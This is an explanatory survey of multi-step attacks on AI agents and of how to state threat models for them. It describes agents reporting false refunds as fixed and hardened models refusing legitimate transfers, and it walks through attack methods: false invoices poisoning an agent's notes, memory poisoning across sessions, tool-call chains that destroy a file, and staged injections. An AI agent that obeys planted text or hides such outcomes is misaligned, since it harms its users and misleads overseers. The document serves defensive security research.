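# Multi-step attacks on AI agents and how to define threat models for them

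## AI agents, their trajectories and the parts of a threat model

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a payment system, and reading what they return. A multi-step attack on an agent, which many papers call a long-horizon attack, is one whose harm depends on two or more causally linked steps, so each action may look harmless on its own. Security researchers describe attacks with threat models, which state who attacks, what they control and know, what they want and what counts as success. Researchers do not yet agree on what a threat model for AI agents should describe, and much of the disagreement stems from how agents work.

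### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", an LLM being a large language model. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, gives a fuller account from inside OpenAI, whose coding agent Codex works like this. A program around the model puts the user's instruction into a prompt and sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to run a tool. If it returns a request, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again, and so on until the model returns a message for the user. An action together with the result it gets back makes one step. A turn begins with one message from the user and can set off hundreds of steps. (In work on attacks, a turn can also mean one opportunity for the attacker to act.)

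An agent's prompt keeps almost everything from earlier steps. In Codex, each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and it still includes all earlier messages and tool calls when the user sends a new message. Text that the agent read at its second step is still there at its fortieth. When the prompt grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, and such a summary can keep a claim but omit that it came from a stranger's email. Many agents also write notes to a file outside the prompt and reload them later, as Anthropic recommends for long tasks.

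Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, put the dependence on earlier text into one line:

aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

The model f draws the action at step t from a probability distribution that depends on the user's prompt p, the record Tr of all actions and results so far, and the agent's stored memory M. Anyone who can write to p, Tr or M can change the probabilities of every later action.

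Ordinary software would keep the user's instructions separate from the data it processes, but language models don't. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a blog post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model only predicts the next token (a short piece of text) from the text so far, whoever wrote it. Codex gives each item in the prompt a role to show how much weight it should carry, with the system's text ranked above the user's. By David C's argument, such labels can make the model less likely to confuse data with instructions, but can't rule it out. Besides making an agent obey a stranger's order, planted text can also change the values the model fills in when it calls a tool, or the way it interprets results it already has, as *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) points out.

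### An office assistant and its trajectory

Take an invented example, a small firm whose office assistant reads invoices, keeps notes and can send payments. The ordered record of messages, actions and results in one run of such an agent is its trajectory. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, a benchmark with five types of long-horizon attack, write it as

⟨p₁, a₁, o₁, r₁⟩ … ⟨pₙ, aₙ, oₙ, rₙ⟩

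where p is a prompt from the user, a an action, o the observation that comes back from the environment and r the agent's response to the user. A slot can stay empty, since an agent often takes many actions on one prompt before it answers. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, use a variant that suits this case better: one opening instruction, then a string of actions and observations, with further messages from the user optional.

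Suppose a fraudster sends the firm an invoice in a real supplier's name, with a false notice that the supplier has changed banks. The trajectory might run as follows.

| Step | Prompt (p) | Action (a) | Observation (o) | Response (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On Monday the user asks the assistant to file new invoices | Opens the invoice | The invoice, with the false bank details | None yet |
| 2 | None | Saves the bank details in its notes | Confirmation | Reports that the filing is done |
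| 3 | On Thursday the user asks it to pay the supplier | Looks up the supplier in its notes | The details from Monday | None yet |
| 4 | None | Sends the payment | Confirmation | Reports the payment |

If an employee asks the assistant to draft a fake invoice in another company's name and it does, a reviewer could catch the harm from that single response. In the table, each step looks legitimate by itself. The user asked the assistant to open the invoice, the notes are meant for saving bank details, and the user ordered the payment. The money still goes to a thief because the false details passed from the invoice into the notes and from the notes into the payment. If the assistant had saved nothing on Monday and used the old details on Thursday, no harm would have followed. Only the payment is a consequential action in the full sense, one with an effect outside the run, though the note becomes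 one too if it outlasts the run.

An attack on an agent will often span more than one trajectory. Suppose an agent saves a note based on a false invoice on Monday, and the user opens a new session on Thursday. Thursday's trajectory starts with a clean prompt and a note that looks like the firm's own record, but it doesn't contain the invoice. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar chain at a help desk. A log entry from a spoofed sender lists a user named Bob as an administrator. The agent accepts this, changes its plan, grants Bob the rights and records them in memory. In a later session, the agent trusts Bob because of that record. Tests that wipe the agent's memory between tasks can't detect this last stage.

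The shortest multi-step attack has two linked steps, in which the agent reads planted text and then acts on it. An attack is not multi-step just because the run is long. If the employee chats with the assistant for an hour and then asks for the fake invoice, the harm may still be in a single response.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The US standards institute NIST (2025) separates direct prompting attacks from indirect prompt injection by who carries them out. In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's main user. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on what the model may produce. Getting the assistant to produce the fake invoice would be a jailbreak if its training should have made it refuse. In direct prompt injection, the user gives instructions that compete with higher-trust ones, such as those of the firm that set the assistant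 up. An employee does this by talking the assistant out of the firm's rule that large payments need a second approval. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions or misleading claims in content that the agent will read, such as the false invoice. The main user is often the victim.

Siu and colleagues distinguish more sharply between jailbreaks and direct injections. A jailbreak asks for something the agent should refuse in every context, such as instructions for a biological weapon, while a direct injection asks for something that would be acceptable if someone else requested it. For example, a company's service agent must not reveal the pricing algorithm to a customer, but it might be allowed to reveal it to an internal auditor.

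In practice the categories overlap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) separates jailbreak from injection by aim, where a jailbreak is meant to break safety rules and an injection is meant to hijack the task, but notes that the two often compound. NIST likewise lists jailbreaking among the techniques an outsider can use inside an indirect injection. It is safer to use "jailbreak" to describe what an attack gets past and "indirect" to describe where it comes from.

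The action alone doesn't show which case it is. For the redefinition paper by Siu and colleagues, one of them went through all 45 injected tasks in two well-known benchmarks, AgentDojo and WASP, and found a plausible innocent explanation for each. Moving $30,000 in transfers of under $10,000, for example, might be a down payment from an account with a daily limit. Siu and colleagues conclude that judging agents by the content of their actions is the wrong approach altogether. That is a strong conclusion to draw from explanations one person made up, which show that an innocent case can exist but not how often one occurs. A filter that stopped many thefts and an occasional honest transfer could still be worth having.

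An agent has to take some direction from outside content, or it could not follow a recipe. Siu and colleagues therefore count an instruction in such content as an indirect injection only if it comes from a source without authority and the resulting action does not serve the user's objective. Under this definition, a recipe that tells a cooking agent to bake at 350°F is not an injection, but an email that tells a summarising agent to send out all customer data is. Yet the same paper treats a recipe page that dictates which of the user's payment cards to charge as a violation, even though the purchase serves the task and so does not meet the second condition. The definition has the same problem with the office assistant, because invoices are meant to tell people where to send money. Whether the payment in step 4 serves the user's objective depends on whether that objective was to pay the invoice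 as written or to pay the supplier, and the user never had a reason to specify which.

### Two positions, and some others

Jiang and colleagues distinguish two places from which an attacker can act. When the user is the adversary, the attacker gives the agent its instructions and so writes some of the prompts p in the trajectory. When the environment is the adversary, the attacker controls content that the agent reads while serving an innocent user, and so writes some of the observations o. In both cases, the attack succeeds if the agent's actions together accomplish the attacker's task.

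An attacker needs very little to occupy the environment position. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test that the authors' security company, Blue41, ran on a digital bank. The tester sent a customer €0.02 and put the injection in the transfer description. When the customer later asked the bank's assistant a routine question about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could then be used to deliver a personalised phishing attack. Criminals are also attempting attacks from this position. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes invoice-fraud emails from October 2026 that targeted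 email-reading agents as well as people.

Some attackers fit neither description well. In *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (2026), the attacker supplies "skills", reusable instruction files that an agent loads for a kind of task. The attack passes through a record that the agent writes while using one skill and reads while using another. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), an ordinary user plants false entries in a memory that later affects a different user. The attacker is therefore a user, but for the victim the attack comes from the environment. Harm can also occur without an attacker. A US government request for information in the Federal Register (2026) distinguishes among hostile inputs, models with deliberate backdoors, and harm caused by models that nobody has compromised.

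### The parts of a threat model

Position is one of seven things a full threat model for an agent has to state. A threat model for the false invoice could state them as follows.

| Part | What it states | The false invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Where the attacker stands | In the environment, as an outsider |
| Access | What the attacker can read and write | Can email the firm; cannot see the notes or the agent's actions |
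| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the model, its tools and the task | Knows who supplies the firm and that it uses an assistant |
| Ability to adapt | Whether the attacker can respond to what the agent or its defence did | Barely: learns only whether money arrives |
| Budget | How many attempts, and how much time and money | A few emails before someone gets suspicious |
| Goal | What the attacker wants | The supplier's money |
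| Success condition | The event that counts as success | A completed payment to the fraudster's account |

Published threat models fill in these rows very differently, and some leave rows blank. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), a study of websites that spy on visiting agents, defines the attacker's access very clearly. The attacker can run a website, log the requests that reach it and place a link to it on a page the agent visits, but cannot see traffic to other sites or alter the agent.

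An attacker can have at least two kinds of knowledge. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) distinguishes knowledge of the model, up to its internal weights, from knowledge of the particular environment the agent works in. A fraudster could have a full copy of the assistant's model and not know which suppliers the firm uses. Defenders often assume that the attacker knows a great deal. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) assumes that the attacker knows the user's task and has a rough forecast of the agent's plan, because a defence that holds against such an attacker will also hold against a less informed one. This reasoning is sound for defences but not for attacks, since an attack that often succeeds when the attacker knows everything may rarely succeed when the attacker has to guess.

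An attacker can adapt before an attack or during it. Jiang and colleagues let the attacker rewrite the next message after seeing how the agent responded to the last one. The attacker in *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* refines the files in a simulation beforehand and cannot change them once the victim's agent is running. The attacker's budget of attempts deserves more attention than it gets, because an attacker who may try a thousand times poses a different threat from one who may try once. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, only the service's rate limits cap the attacker's queries, and NIST warns that current tests may miss weaknesses that people with "more time, resourcing, or luck" could exploit.

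An attacker's goal usually falls into one of three traditional categories of computer security: stealing information, corrupting what a system does, or stopping it from working. NIST adds a fourth for generative AI, getting the system to help with something its owner forbids. The success condition defines the goal as an event that a tester can check, and it is the part of a threat model that multi-step attacks complicate most. In the fraud example, success could mean that the false details entered the notes, that the assistant tried to pay, or that the money left the account. If the bank blocks the transfer, the attack fails under the third condition but still succeeds under the first two. An attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker reached the stated goal, therefore means little until the tester has chosen a success condition.

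Researchers also disagree about which part of an attack a threat model should focus on. Some focus on the single step, because any harm has to come from some action, and a defender who checks each action properly can stop it there. Others focus on the whole sequence, because actions that are each ordinary can do damage together. A third group follows the attacker's campaign through its stages, from the first foothold to the final theft, including what happens between runs. A fourth asks whether text from an untrusted source can reach a consequential action, regardless of the attacker's plan.

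## The view that each step can be secured on its own

An attack that needs four steps fails if the agent refuses even one of them, so the defender doesn't need to know the attacker's plan. If the office assistant never accepts new bank details from an email without checking them, it doesn't matter whether the fraudster wanted one payment or a year of them.

Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking Agent Backbones* that a developer can test each model decision on its own, because the prompt contains everything the model has to go on, including what came from earlier steps. Many agents also run on the same model, so a model that is harder to fool makes all of them safer.

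The prompt may lack the one fact that matters. On Thursday, for example, the office assistant sees its own note but not the invoice. The defender can still stop the attack on Monday, when the invoice is in the prompt, or train the assistant to ask about any account it hasn't paid before.

### Ranking instructions by source

The role labels in an agent's prompt help only if the model has learned to act on them. Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers train models to rank instructions by source, and OpenAI now ranks them in this order: system, developer, user, tool. The system message comes from the company that made the model, and the developer message comes from whoever built the application. Tool messages carry whatever the agent fetches, including web pages and emails.

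Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule exactly. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set of responses that the i-th source in the ranking would accept. Going down the ranking,

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if none is.

A lower-ranked source can narrow the choice, but the model ignores it where it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. Suppose the firm has told the office assistant that large payments need a second approval, and an invoice includes an instruction to skip the approval because the matter is urgent. The model ignores that instruction because it conflicts with the firm's rule. The false bank details are harder to handle, because ranking settles conflicts between instructions, and a false account number may not conflict with any of them. A payment to the thief's account satisfies both the user's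 order and the invoice.

A model trained to follow the ranking may instead learn a cruder rule, such as refusing whenever a password comes up. Guo and colleagues therefore used tasks that are easy apart from the conflict. In one, a system message forbids the model to reveal a PIN, and a short program checks whether the PIN appears in the response. A second model, with its safety training removed, writes the lower-ranked message. It tests a draft on the current version of the model being trained, revises it based on the result, and submits its best attempt when its tries run out. The researchers then use reinforcement learning to reward responses that pass the check. In some tasks the password isn't secret, and refusing to give it counts as a failure.

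After this training, GPT-5-Mini, a small model, resisted 100% of the attacks in OpenAI's own collection of fixed prompt injections, up from 44%. On a public test, CyberSecEval 2, it improved only from 88% to 91%. A harder trial used 127 paid testers, who could revise their attacks as often as they liked and shared a bounty, usually $510, for each kind of task they broke. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they averaged 33 attempts per task on the original and 52 on the trained model. When a second copy of the model checked each response, their success rate fell to 7.1%. Most of these tasks concerned a single response, such as keeping a PIN secret, so the trial measured the skill a step-by-step defence needs but not how an agent with tools would use it.

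### Atlas and its successors

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes similar training for a working agent that clicks and types in the user's browser. OpenAI again used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. A realistic goal, such as getting the agent to send an email or make a bank transfer, takes many steps, and the outcome is clear only at the end. Reinforcement learning can handle such late, infrequent rewards. The attacker could also test a draft injection in a simulator, which returned the browser agent's full reasoning and actions, and improve the draft before using it. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, and OpenAI hopes this advantage will let its own attacker find weaknesses first.

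According to OpenAI, most earlier automated testing had produced simple failures, such as making the agent output a particular phrase or make one wrong tool call. The new automated attacker led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and used some strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker puts a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, treats it as authoritative and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive.

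The resignation example fits the single-step view fairly well. The agent took several actions, but its one decisive mistake was treating a stranger's email as an order. OpenAI needed the whole run to discover the attack and could then train the model to make a better decision at one point in it. The company released a retrained agent to all Atlas users and used records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and other safeguards. Its post gives no attack success rates from before or after the retraining, so outsiders can't tell how much the retraining helped.

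OpenAI also concedes that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will probably never be fully "solved", and that the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult. It advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, read its requests for confirmation carefully and give it narrow tasks. A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) objected that browsers with such agents give authority to a system designed without strong isolation or clear permissions, and training the model provides neither.

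OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a much stronger successor to the Atlas attacker, trained against a collection of defending models that were learning at the same time. The attacker earned a reward for each valid failure it caused, and the defenders earned one for resisting and still finishing their original task. In scenarios outside its training, GPT-Red succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers. After practising on a simulation, it also attacked an AI agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

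OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell for only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that attacks arriving through tools and outside content still succeeded more often, and these are the attacks that matter when the environment is the adversary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of these indirect injections that the model resisted in internal tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so it failed about one eighteenth as often. Those tests come from the GPT-Red programme, which also supplied the training, so they mostly show how Astra handles the kind of attacks it was trained to resist.

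The same card includes a test by the security company Gray Swan with 1,810 attacks from its public competitions. Gray Swan estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a given goal would succeed against Astra with safeguards on, and a 27.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap between 0.21% and 8.5% comes partly from the different attacks and partly from counting 15 attempts instead of one, and the second effect grows with each further attempt. The attacks date from early 2026, before Astra came out, so none were tailored to it.

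The same model's resistance to attack can also vary a lot by setting. *When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026) discusses Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from February 2026. Over 200 attempts, attackers never succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, their success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A defender who plans to rely on one strong link therefore has to measure that link in the agent's actual setting.

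### Threat snapshots and the probability of a chain

Bazinska and colleagues propose measuring this with a threat snapshot, which captures an agent at one moment. The snapshot records what the agent does, how it reached that point and the full context the model would receive next. It also specifies the attacker's goal, where in the context the attack is inserted and how to score the model's output from 0 to 1. For example, one can test a travel-planning agent without building it, using only the context it would have after reading a malicious website and a check for whether the phishing link appears in the itinerary.

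The researchers built ten such agents with three levels of defence each and turned them into an online game. Players submitted 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded, and the researchers tried the strongest 210 on 34 models. Letting a model reason before it answered usually made it more secure, but larger models were not reliably safer than smaller ones. Testing with weak attacks would have been misleading, since the 210 strongest had an average score of 0.56 across models, compared with 0.18 for the attacks in the public dataset, which leaves out the best ones.

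The benchmark covers only single steps, but Bazinska and colleagues explain how to split a longer attack into a chain of snapshots. One example is Crescendo, a jailbreak in which the user moves from harmless questions to a forbidden one over several turns. They divide it into three model decisions. The attacker succeeds at the first two if the model goes along with a borderline request, and at the third if it produces the harmful content. The other example has a research agent that reads the web and a trading agent that acts on its reports. One snapshot tests whether a malicious page can get text into the report, and another tests whether text in the report can trigger a purchase.

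To get from the scores to the risk of the whole attack, Bazinska and colleagues take the lowest score in the chain. Suppose an attack has two necessary steps, A and B, which succeed with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4. Both can't succeed more often than the rarer one does:

P(A and B) ≤ min(0.5, 0.4) = 0.4

If step A succeeds with probability 0.5 and step B with probability 0.4, the chain succeeds with probability 0.4 only if A succeeds every time B does. If the two steps are independent, the probability is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. It could be zero if every attempt that gets past A fails at B.

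Snapshots allow a better estimate than the minimum. The second snapshot starts from a context in which the first step has already worked, so its score measures how often B succeeds given A. The probability of the chain is then P(A) × P(B given A), which is again 0.2. This calculation doesn't assume independence, but it does need a realistic starting context. Bazinska and colleagues fill in the model's earlier replies with what they would expect in a successful attack, and if the real replies are more cautious, the second score will be too high. The scores must also be success rates, but some snapshots give partial credit, and an average of partial credits isn't a probability.

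Bazinska and colleagues call the minimum a "lower bound" on the risk because an attacker might reach the same result by routes the chain leaves out. Such routes do make the total risk at least as high as the risk from this chain, but the minimum is the most that this chain's risk could be. If the two steps above are the only route and the second score holds given the first, the true risk is 0.2, half the supposed lower bound of 0.4. With enough other routes the total could exceed 0.4, but the two scores give no evidence that it does.

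They make a similar claim for the benchmark as a whole, that a model weak against single-step attacks will also be weak against longer ones. They say this sets "a lower bound on system security". If the premise is right, a bad score actually sets an upper bound, because it limits how secure the system can be. Without further argument, a good score implies nothing about longer attacks.

The product of the steps' success rates is the more encouraging formula for the single-step view. If each of ten steps succeeds half the time, regardless of what came before, the chain succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. Halving any one step's success rate also halves the chain's, so the defender can work on whichever step is easiest to secure. For example, the office assistant can hardly refuse to open invoices, but it can question a new account number.

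A ten-step attack may not give the agent ten real chances to resist, though. Once the Atlas agent had accepted the email as an order, it had little reason to refuse the actions that carried it out. If the first step succeeds half the time and each of the nine after it succeeds 99% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 46% of the time, so the later steps add little protection beyond the first. Experiments are needed to determine whether spreading an attack over more steps helps the attacker in practice.

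### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, give the best reason to doubt that any step is as secure as its test scores suggest. They took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and adapted their attacks to each one. An automated attacker proposed inputs, scored the results, kept the best and tried again, sometimes using reinforcement learning and sometimes a search that mutated earlier attempts. More than 500 people also attacked defences in an online competition. Against most of the defences, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

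Meta SecAlign is the closest example of this view, since it trains the model to resist injections. Its developers reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but Nasr and colleagues later reached 96%. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the malicious task, so the 96% already accounts for attacks that fail at later steps.

Defenders can answer that these attackers had help. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, and they let the attacker see the confidence scores of filters that screen for injections. The invoice fraudster gets no such feedback. This lack of feedback lowers the risk from casual criminals but offers little protection against a patient one. Human testers with limited information broke every defence they tried, and GPT-Red reached the live vending machine by practising on a copy.

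A better answer is that the broken defences had been trained against a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues themselves say that such training fails, while training against attacks that keep improving against the current model has brought meaningful robustness in other fields, at least against the kinds of attack used in training. IH-Challenge, on which Nasr also worked, trains that way, and its human testers' success rate fell by two thirds even though they were free to adapt.

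The same researchers also measured the limits of this gain. When they froze the improved model and trained a new attacker against it, the attacker's success rate climbed steadily, though adding a monitor slowed the climb. A trained model therefore seems to resist attacks only until somebody puts enough effort into attacking that version, and OpenAI's plan to keep finding attacks on Atlas and retraining reflects this limit. For Astra, the most informative test would be to train an attacker from scratch against the finished model, but neither prompt-injection test in its card does that.

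### What hardening does to legitimate work

Error rates also compound across the steps of legitimate tasks. If a model wrongly refuses 2% of the time at each step of a ten-step task, it gets through without a refusal only about 82% of the time. A false-refusal rate that seems trivial in a chatbot can therefore be a nuisance in an agent.

*The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) tested how much training against injections reduces a model's ability to do legitimate work. The researchers gave 97 AgentDojo tasks to small open models with and without this training, and allowed ten steps for each task. They added an attack-like phrase to 30% of the tool results but included no real attacks. They also recorded whether the model's first action, taken before it had read any tool result, was valid. StruQ trains the model to keep instructions and data apart with markers, while SecAlign trains it to prefer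 safe responses over ones that obey an injection.

| Model | Training against injections | Valid first action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

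Mistral with SecAlign became practically useless as an agent. In one task it checked a bank balance and then refused nine times in a row to make the transfer the user wanted. Li and Zhao explain the losses as a cascade in which the model refuses, the program around it treats the refusal as an error and asks again, and the cycle repeats until the agent runs out of steps.

The paper's results only partly support that explanation. Llama with StruQ got its first action wrong on 77% of tasks but still completed 80% of all tasks, so it must usually have recovered. The table clearly shows damage to some agents, but a failed first step doesn't reliably predict it.

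Li and Zhao also report that hardened models refused fewer attacks than the originals. Llama 3 refused 82.7% of a set of 289 attacks before SecAlign training and 26.7% after. But Li and Zhao chose 160 of the 289 because an original model had refused them and a hardened one had not. The set therefore shows what kinds of attack hardened models can miss, such as malicious requests in code or presented as routine testing, but not that training makes models less secure overall.

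Proponents reply that training a model to resist attacks doesn't have to make it less useful. Meta SecAlign, which had such training, completed only one percentage point fewer tasks than Llama 3 without it. Guo and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on what the training rewards. When they left out the tasks that penalise needless refusal, their model's helpfulness score fell from 0.77 to 0.61. Even with those tasks, the share of its ordinary chat answers that beat those of an older model, o1, fell from 71% to 66%. OpenAI reports that training GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red left its normal capabilities intact and didn't lead it to refuse legitimate requests by default.

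Li and Zhao tested only models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards, so their worst figures probably don't apply to a model like Astra. But Nasr and colleagues broke Meta SecAlign, the only defence in Li and Zhao's study that barely reduced the model's usefulness, 96% of the time. The evidence that a model can be both hard to hijack and fully useful comes mainly from OpenAI's tests of its own larger models.

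## The view that only the whole sequence shows the attack

A defence that checks each step separately can't stop an attack in which no single step looks wrong. *STAC* (Li, He et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that manages a folder containing a patent application. A user asks it to compress the document into a ZIP archive to save space, then to delete the original because the archive holds the same content. The user then says the disk is filling up and asks it to delete all ZIP files. Each request is ordinary, but together they destroy the only copy of the document.

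The number of copies goes from one to two, back to one and then to zero. If the user had asked the agent to clear out the archives first, the same three actions would have left the document safe in a new archive. A check on the bulk deletion alone can't tell the two cases apart, so it must allow the deletion in both or block it in both. Blocking it would also stop everyone who only wants to delete old files. *AGATE* (2026), a paper on defending agents, calls such attacks compositional. The individual operations can all be legitimate, and whether the combination does harm depends on their order, the values the agent fills in and who authorised them.

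Rules written for each tool can also miss multi-step attacks. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a defence of this kind didn't react to them, because each call can satisfy its own rule. Researchers who take the sequence view therefore want a threat model to describe the whole trajectory, since the harm may not come from any single action.

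### STAC's chains of tool calls

For STAC (sequential tool attack chaining), Li and colleagues generated 483 cases in which the attacker is the user. Each is a chain of two to six tool calls, designed so that only the last is harmful. They ran the chains in simulated environments, such as a bank account or an office mailbox, to make sure that the calls worked. The agent under test then received a history in which it seemed to have already made the earlier calls. An attacker model had up to three turns to get the agent to make the last call, and could change its approach after each reply.

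On average, the eight agents made the last call in 80.0% of cases after one turn and 91.2% after three. Seven ended above 90%. Magistral Small ended at 77.8%, which seems to reflect lack of skill more than caution, since it refused only 2.3% of the time. All eight models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. In a small test with real tools, where the attacker had to discover what the environment contained, the success rate against GPT-4.1 was 35.5%.

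Because the agent was given a ready-made history, the 91.2% measures how often it takes the last step when the earlier steps have already been taken. In the earlier notation for a two-step chain, this is P(B given A), not the probability of the whole chain. The early requests are so ordinary that an agent would probably grant nearly all of them, which would make the two probabilities similar. But Li and colleagues didn't measure this, and they list a fully live test as future work.

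### AgentLAB's five attack types

AgentLAB, by Jiang and colleagues, is broader, with 644 cases in 28 environments. Its five attack types differ in who the attacker is and which part of the trajectory the attacker writes.

| Attack type | Attacker | What changes in the trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Intent hijacking | User | The prompts build up a false reason for a harmful task until the agent carries it out |
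| Tool chaining | User | Each prompt asks for a harmless-looking tool call, and together the calls accomplish the harmful task |
| Objective drifting | Environment | Planted text in many observations gradually changes what the agent is trying to achieve |
| Task injection | Environment | Planted observations lead the agent from the user's task to the attacker's through a plausible extra action |
| Memory poisoning | Environment | A planted observation becomes a saved memory, which changes what the agent does later |

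In the paper's example of intent hijacking, the attacker poses as an internal auditor and first asks for a summary of the company's vendor emails and a memo about scam messages. By the fifth turn, the agent is setting up a rule that deletes messages from every mailbox in the organisation. Each request sounds like the next piece of audit work, but according to Jiang and colleagues, the agent would refuse the last one without the build-up.

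Tool chaining follows the design of STAC. *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* (2026) tests similar attacks on agents for chemistry and materials research. It counts a sequence of calls as a chain only if a later call depends on the state left by an earlier one.

Objective drifting may fit the sequence view best. In one test, a shopping agent must find a men's T-shirt under $70 and keep the cost down. Without an attack, it buys one for $13.71. When the product pages and search results contain text praising premium quality, it buys a similar shirt for $49.99. That purchase is within the limit and meets the stated requirements, so it looks wrong only to someone who remembers the instruction about cost and the cheaper shirts the agent saw earlier. Some of the planted text was less subtle and openly told agents to disregard the instruction to save money.

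In task injection, the attacker connects two unrelated tasks. Suppose the user wants a new calendar entry and the attacker wants the agent to send an email. An order to send the email would stand out, so the attacker plants a reason to search the mailbox first, and the email then seems to follow from the search. Memory poisoning works across separate runs, as with the office assistant's false note.

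The success rates, in percent, vary widely among types and agents:

| Agent | Intent hijacking | Tool chaining | Objective drifting | Task injection | Memory poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 78.1 | 96.3 | 92.2 | 93.1 | 48.0 |
| Llama-3.1 | 53.3 | 90.4 | 67.4 | 86.6 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0 | 94.1 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8 | 94.6 | 73.7 | 21.5 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2 | 95.9 | 15.8 | 43.1 | 67.3 |
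| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 27.2 | 73.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 38.8 |

(Jiang and colleagues also give GPT-5.1 an overall rate of 69.9%, but its five rates average 60.2%.)

Tool chaining was the most effective type of attack against all six agents. Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted every task injection, but tool chaining succeeded against it 73.3% of the time, compared with 27.2% for intent hijacking. Jiang and colleagues conclude that its safeguards work against attempts to persuade it to do a harmful task, but not when the task is split into a series of harmless requests.

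The gap between 0% and 73.3% has other possible explanations. It depends partly on who is attacking, because an agent is supposed to obey its user and distrust text from strangers. Intent hijacking is a fairer comparison for tool chaining because the user is the attacker in both, but the attacker had at most seven turns for hijacking and 20 for chaining. The results still expose a weakness in the single-step view's main remedy, since a model can learn to ignore injected text almost perfectly and remain easy for a user to exploit by asking for one reasonable thing at a time.

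### Staged prompt injection

An outsider who can only plant text in advance can also build an attack from ordinary-looking steps. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blocking at the Boundary*, define a staged prompt injection as an indirect injection that meets three conditions:

- The attacker has tailored the planted text and its location to the user's task.
- At least two causally connected stages each materially advance a goal that the attacker fixed beforehand.
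- The agent carries on with the user's work and delivers the kind of result the user asked for, although that result may be wrong.

The false invoice sent to the office assistant meets all three conditions. It names a real supplier, it takes effect first through the notes and then through the payment, and the user gets the filing and the payment report as usual.

Liu and colleagues describe an agent that compares a shop's refunds with its orders, payments and returns. In a normal run, it issues two refunds that are due and notes that a third customer has already had one. In the attacked run, the response to the first refund includes a false message saying that the third customer's refund never arrived and that the payment processor returned the money. The agent checks the order, the amount and the payee against genuine records, and all match. It then refunds the third customer again, for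 $3,612.59, and lists the payment as a problem it has fixed in a report that is otherwise complete.

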